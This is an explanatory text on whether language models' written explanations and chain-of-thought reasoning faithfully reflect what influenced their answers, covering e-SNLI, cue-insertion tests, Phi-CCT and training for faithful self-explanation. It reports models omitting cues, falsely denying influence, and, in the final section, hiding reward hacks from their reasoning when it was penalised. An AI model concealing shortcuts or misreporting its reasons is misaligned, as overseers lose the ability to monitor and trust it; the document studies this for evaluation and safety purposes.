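ContextCite and similar methods score sentences that already exist. When a model writes its own explanation, it can include facts and connections that appear nowhere in the input. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations written by people and used them to train networks to write their own.

The e-SNLI dataset adds written explanations to SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the second is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

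A word heatmap could highlight "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed", and a sentence heatmap could highlight the whole first sentence. Neither heatmap could show that holding a stick takes a hand, which is why the two sentences conflict. In another pair, a woman stands behind a child on a swing, and the second sentence calls them mother and daughter. The label is neutral because nothing in the first sentence shows that they are related, and a heatmap can't highlight a missing fact. A written explanation can also give a general rule, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women."

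The annotators first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. Camburu and colleagues also checked that each explanation contained words the annotator had not highlighted, because they believed a correct explanation has to state the link between the key words.

A network that relies on a shortcut is less likely to write a correct explanation than to choose the correct label. In SNLI, certain words in the second sentence indicate the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A network that read only the second sentence chose the right label for 66 of 100 test pairs but wrote a correct explanation for only about 7. A correct explanation is therefore good evidence that a network used the first sentence to write it. But the network could still have chosen the label because of a word like "sleeping"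 and used the first sentence only for the explanation.

### Explaining before or after the decision

Camburu and colleagues built two kinds of network, one that predicts before explaining and one that explains before predicting. The predict-first network turns the two sentences into a vector, and a classifier uses the vector to choose a label. Another component then writes an explanation from the same vector and the chosen label, so the explanation can't affect the label.

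In the explain-first design, one network writes an explanation from the two sentences. A second network, trained separately, chooses the label from the explanation alone.

| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 35% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.6% | 50% |
| Explanation written with attention, then label | 81.7% | 64% |

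The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. For the predict-first network, they counted only the 80 pairs it labeled correctly. The gap between the two orders may be partly due to tuning, since they chose the predict-first network's settings for label accuracy and the explain-first network's settings for its explanations.

The explain-first design resembles a select-then-predict model because the second network receives only the explanation. It also shares the weakness that the text can carry a label chosen for some other reason. Given explanations written by people, the second network predicted the right label 96.8% of the time. People probably phrase their explanations differently for each label, such as using "implies" for entailment and "just because" for neutral pairs. The first network could learn to predict "contradiction" whenever "sleeping" appears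 and encode that label in the phrasing of its explanation.

A language model can explain its answer after giving it, or it can write step-by-step reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought. A model that writes a chain of thought can still read the question when it answers, so its answer doesn't have to depend on the reasoning. In the explain-first design, by contrast, the second network receives only the explanation. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted errors, and models could still reach the correct answer.

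The removal methods in the previous section show how much an answer depends on each step of the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the explanation

Two research teams published tests for such omissions in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them. Atanasova and colleagues changed the input in ways that altered a model's prediction, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the changes.

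Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate the method with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model has to choose whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose it chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stayed late". Nothing else in the question changed, so the added word caused the new answer. An explanation of that answer discloses the cause if it mentions that secrecy fits better with taking credit, but leaves it out if it only discusses office ambition, however sensible it sounds.

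The simplest measure is the share of changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue. It leaves out the explanations a model writes when the cue has no effect. In a hypothetical test, researchers add a cue to 100 questions, and it changes 40 answers from each of two models. Both models mention the cue in 30 of those 40 explanations, so both score 75%. In the other 60 explanations, the first model mentions the cue 10 times and the second 45 times. The second model therefore mentions the cue three-quarters of the time whether or not it changed the answer, so a mention doesn't help a reader tell whether the cue had an effect.

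Cheah and colleagues therefore use a correlation called Phi-CCT. If a is the number of cases where the cue changed the answer and the explanation mentions it, b where it changed the answer without a mention, c where the explanation mentions a cue that changed nothing, and d the remaining cases, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The first model scores (30 × 50 − 10 × 10)/2,400, or about 0.58, and the second scores 0.

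### Twelve reasoning models

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. He ran each question without a cue and then with each of six cues, all of which suggested the same wrong answer. A cue counted as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer. Five of the cues were text added to the prompt, and they were influential in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third. (The sixth reordered the options and rarely had any effect.)

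Young used two methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue to reach the answer. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three language models judged only the texts without a match.

| Cue | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
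|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the prompt list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from Sonnet's judgements that models acknowledge social pressure less often than cues that involve breaking rules. The phrase search doesn't support this, since it ranks the professor's opinion as the most often acknowledged cue, while Sonnet's judgements rank it second to last. The two methods probably disagree because they count different things. If a model mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, the phrase search counts an acknowledgement, but Sonnet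 may not. The mention is enough to alert an auditor to the cue, but someone who reads the text as the model's reasons would still be misled, because the professor's opinion appears to have played no part.

The judging method also affects comparisons between models. By Sonnet's count, the models acknowledged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the influential cues. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by this count, with 68.3%, but first under the other method, with 98.9%. Young did not check either method against human labels. The panel's texts were also cut to 4,000 characters (roughly 1,000 tokens), although one model's reasoning had a median length of 3,818 tokens, so the panel could have missed an acknowledgement near the end.

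In an earlier test with the same types of cue, Yanda Chen and colleagues found much lower rates of acknowledgement, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the cues and the rule for counting a mention.

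Young searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answers separately, and found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the prompt asked only for a choice of answer, and a short reply has little room to explain how the model reached it. Still, users who see only the final answer usually won't learn about the cue.

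### Omissions without a planted cue

Researchers who plant a cue in a prompt know exactly what they changed, but everyday prompts rarely contain a false answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. If it gives a different argument for each answer, it probably chose at least one of the answers first and then built an argument to fit. The paper reports that reasoning models generally do better than other models on such tests but are still not entirely faithful.

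This method detects that something is wrong but doesn't identify what the explanation left out. To find the omission, researchers have to guess which features of the input might matter and test them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents an automated pipeline for detecting biases that language models fail to mention. The pipeline could suit decisions such as hiring, where an auditor can't list every irrelevant detail in advance.

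A model may also disclose some kinds of influence much more readily than others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. Testing only with harmful hints would have made its explanations look far more complete than they were.

### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

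An explanation that omits some influences can still help people predict or monitor a model. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring without exactly matching the model's computation, as long as it is related to the behaviour people are worried about. In Hong and Roth's experiment, reasoning written before an answer also helped the predicting model, though mostly by giving it general information about the questions.

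Incomplete reasoning can be more useful for auditing a model than for explaining one decision. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of influential cues, so a person who reads its reasoning for one influenced answer will probably not learn about the cue. An auditor who reads its reasoning for five such answers has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one acknowledgement, if the omissions are independent. They may not be, since a model might consistently omit one kind of cue. Step-3.5-Flash, for example, acknowledged the claim about its earlier answer only 13.9% of the time.

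Some researchers design methods in which the answer depends on the written steps. In a method by Lyu and colleagues, which Young also describes, a language model translates the question into a program, and a computer runs it to get the answer. Anyone can check that the answer follows from the steps. As with a selected sentence, this check doesn't cover how the model came to write those steps, so a cue could still influence the translation. The method also works only for questions that can be turned into a program.

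### Faithfulness or only consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2024 that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. In the Jordan example, researchers compare two answers and one explanation, but they don't examine the computation that connected "secretly" to the second answer. A model could have learned that words like "secretly" tend to change answers, and mention them for that reason, without any access to how it produced this answer.

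The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. If the word changed the answer and the explanation doesn't refer to it even indirectly, the explanation has left out a cause, whatever happened inside the model. An explanation that does mention the word is right about that one cause, but the steps it describes between the word and the answer may still be invented.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use the narrower term "self-consistency" and measure it in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They compute attribution scores for the words of a question twice, once for the model's answer and once for its explanation, and correlate the two rankings. In one example, the model answered "windy" to a question about sails, and the word "sails" strongly influenced that choice. The answer's scores had a correlation of 0.25 with those for an explanation about wind filling the sails, and 0.08 with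 those for an explanation that emphasised calm seas.

Researchers tested two Llama models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The average correlations were 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients, and were similar for right and wrong answers. The researchers then trained the models to prefer the explanations with the highest correlations. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not to the other attribution method, so the models may have learned to score well on one method more than to give better reasons.

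A deeper problem is that the measure tests which words in the prompt influenced the explanation, without checking what the explanation claims. Suppose a professor's opinion determined the answer, and the model then writes "The professor's opinion did not affect my choice." The word "professor" in the prompt would strongly influence both the answer and this sentence, so the two sets of scores could agree closely even though the sentence is false. A cue test with a careful judge would catch the false denial.

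### Training models to report what influenced them

The correct explanation of a model's decision depends on that model's behaviour, so nobody can write it in advance. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) use leave-one-out to find the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's label. They then train the model to name that word when asked which word mattered most.

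The model generates this one-word explanation itself, just as it would generate a full-sentence explanation. To test it, the researchers remove the word the model named and check whether the label changes. For the sentiment of tweets, the share of labels that changed rose from 12.0% before training to 30.0% afterwards for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 14.0% to 25.5% for one with 13 billion.

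With these figures, the trained models were fairly close to the limit for one-word explanations. The training examples changed the label only 34.2% and 30.4% of the time. With two possible labels, no other single word could have done better, because the word that lowers the label's probability most is the one most likely to push it below one half. The texts whose labels didn't change probably contain redundant evidence, as Serrano and Smith found in longer documents.

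Doi and colleagues also tested full-sentence explanations, in which the model rewrites the text to reverse its own label. Training the larger model on such rewrites raised its success rate on tweets from 30.3% to 59.5% but lowered it on SNLI from 24.3% to 19.2%. Models trained on one style of explanation generally improved at the others too, so a model that had learned to name the decisive word also became better at rewriting the sentence. Training on the correct labels alone helped little, which suggests that the gains came from the explanations.

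Cheah and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on freely written explanations. They first trained the models only to predict whether an inserted word had changed their answer. On random words, the correlation between prediction and truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their answers, these models still failed to mention the words, and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision.

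The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many explanations and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an influential word or left out one that had no influence. Phi-CCT for random words rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For cues such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same two figures for the earlier prediction training, so one pair may be a copying error.

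The skill carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of cue. Llama reached only 0.18 on teachers' opinions after training on random words, and the other three combinations of model and direction did not show the same effect. This is a serious limit because real influences are more varied than either kind of cue.

The reward also has weaknesses. The program that detects mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, so it would count an explanation that names the word but denies its influence as a mention. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which words were influential, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels.

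### Heatmaps and written reasons under the same test

The model used its attention weights to compute its output, even if they are a poor guide to its decision. A written explanation is another output, which the model generates one token at a time, with new attention weights at each step. In writing it, the model may draw on information that had no part in the decision.

A written explanation can be clear enough to test and find false. If a model writes that a professor's opinion did not affect its answer, anyone can remove the opinion, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. A bright colour on the word "professor" can be tested only after someone decides what the brightness means.

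Researchers can still test attention weights and written explanations in similar ways. In the hate speech experiments by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, attention scores tracked the effect of group words fairly well in BERT but poorly in Qwen3-4B. In the two models that Cheah and colleagues trained, the correlation between what influenced a decision and what the explanation mentioned was close to zero before reinforcement learning. The tasks and models differ too much to rank the two kinds of explanation, but the results give no reason to assume that a language model's own account is more faithful than its attention heatmap just because it is easier to understand.

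### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Pruthi and colleagues showed that penalizing attention to gender words removes those words from the heatmap while the model still uses them. Google found a similar effect in written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The passage concerns reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

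In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the system that penalised shortcuts could also see the model's reasoning. During the run, the frequency of words related to shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

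Google also examined a comparable run in which that system no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, say the reasoning was exposed by accident and cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

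A model may not disclose its shortcuts even when training leaves its reasoning alone. Young reports that in the experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues, models that learned to exploit reward hacks mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Training that rewards only the final result doesn't encourage a model to describe how it got there. Penalizing descriptions of a shortcut makes this problem worse, because the model can then score higher by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning than by not taking it.
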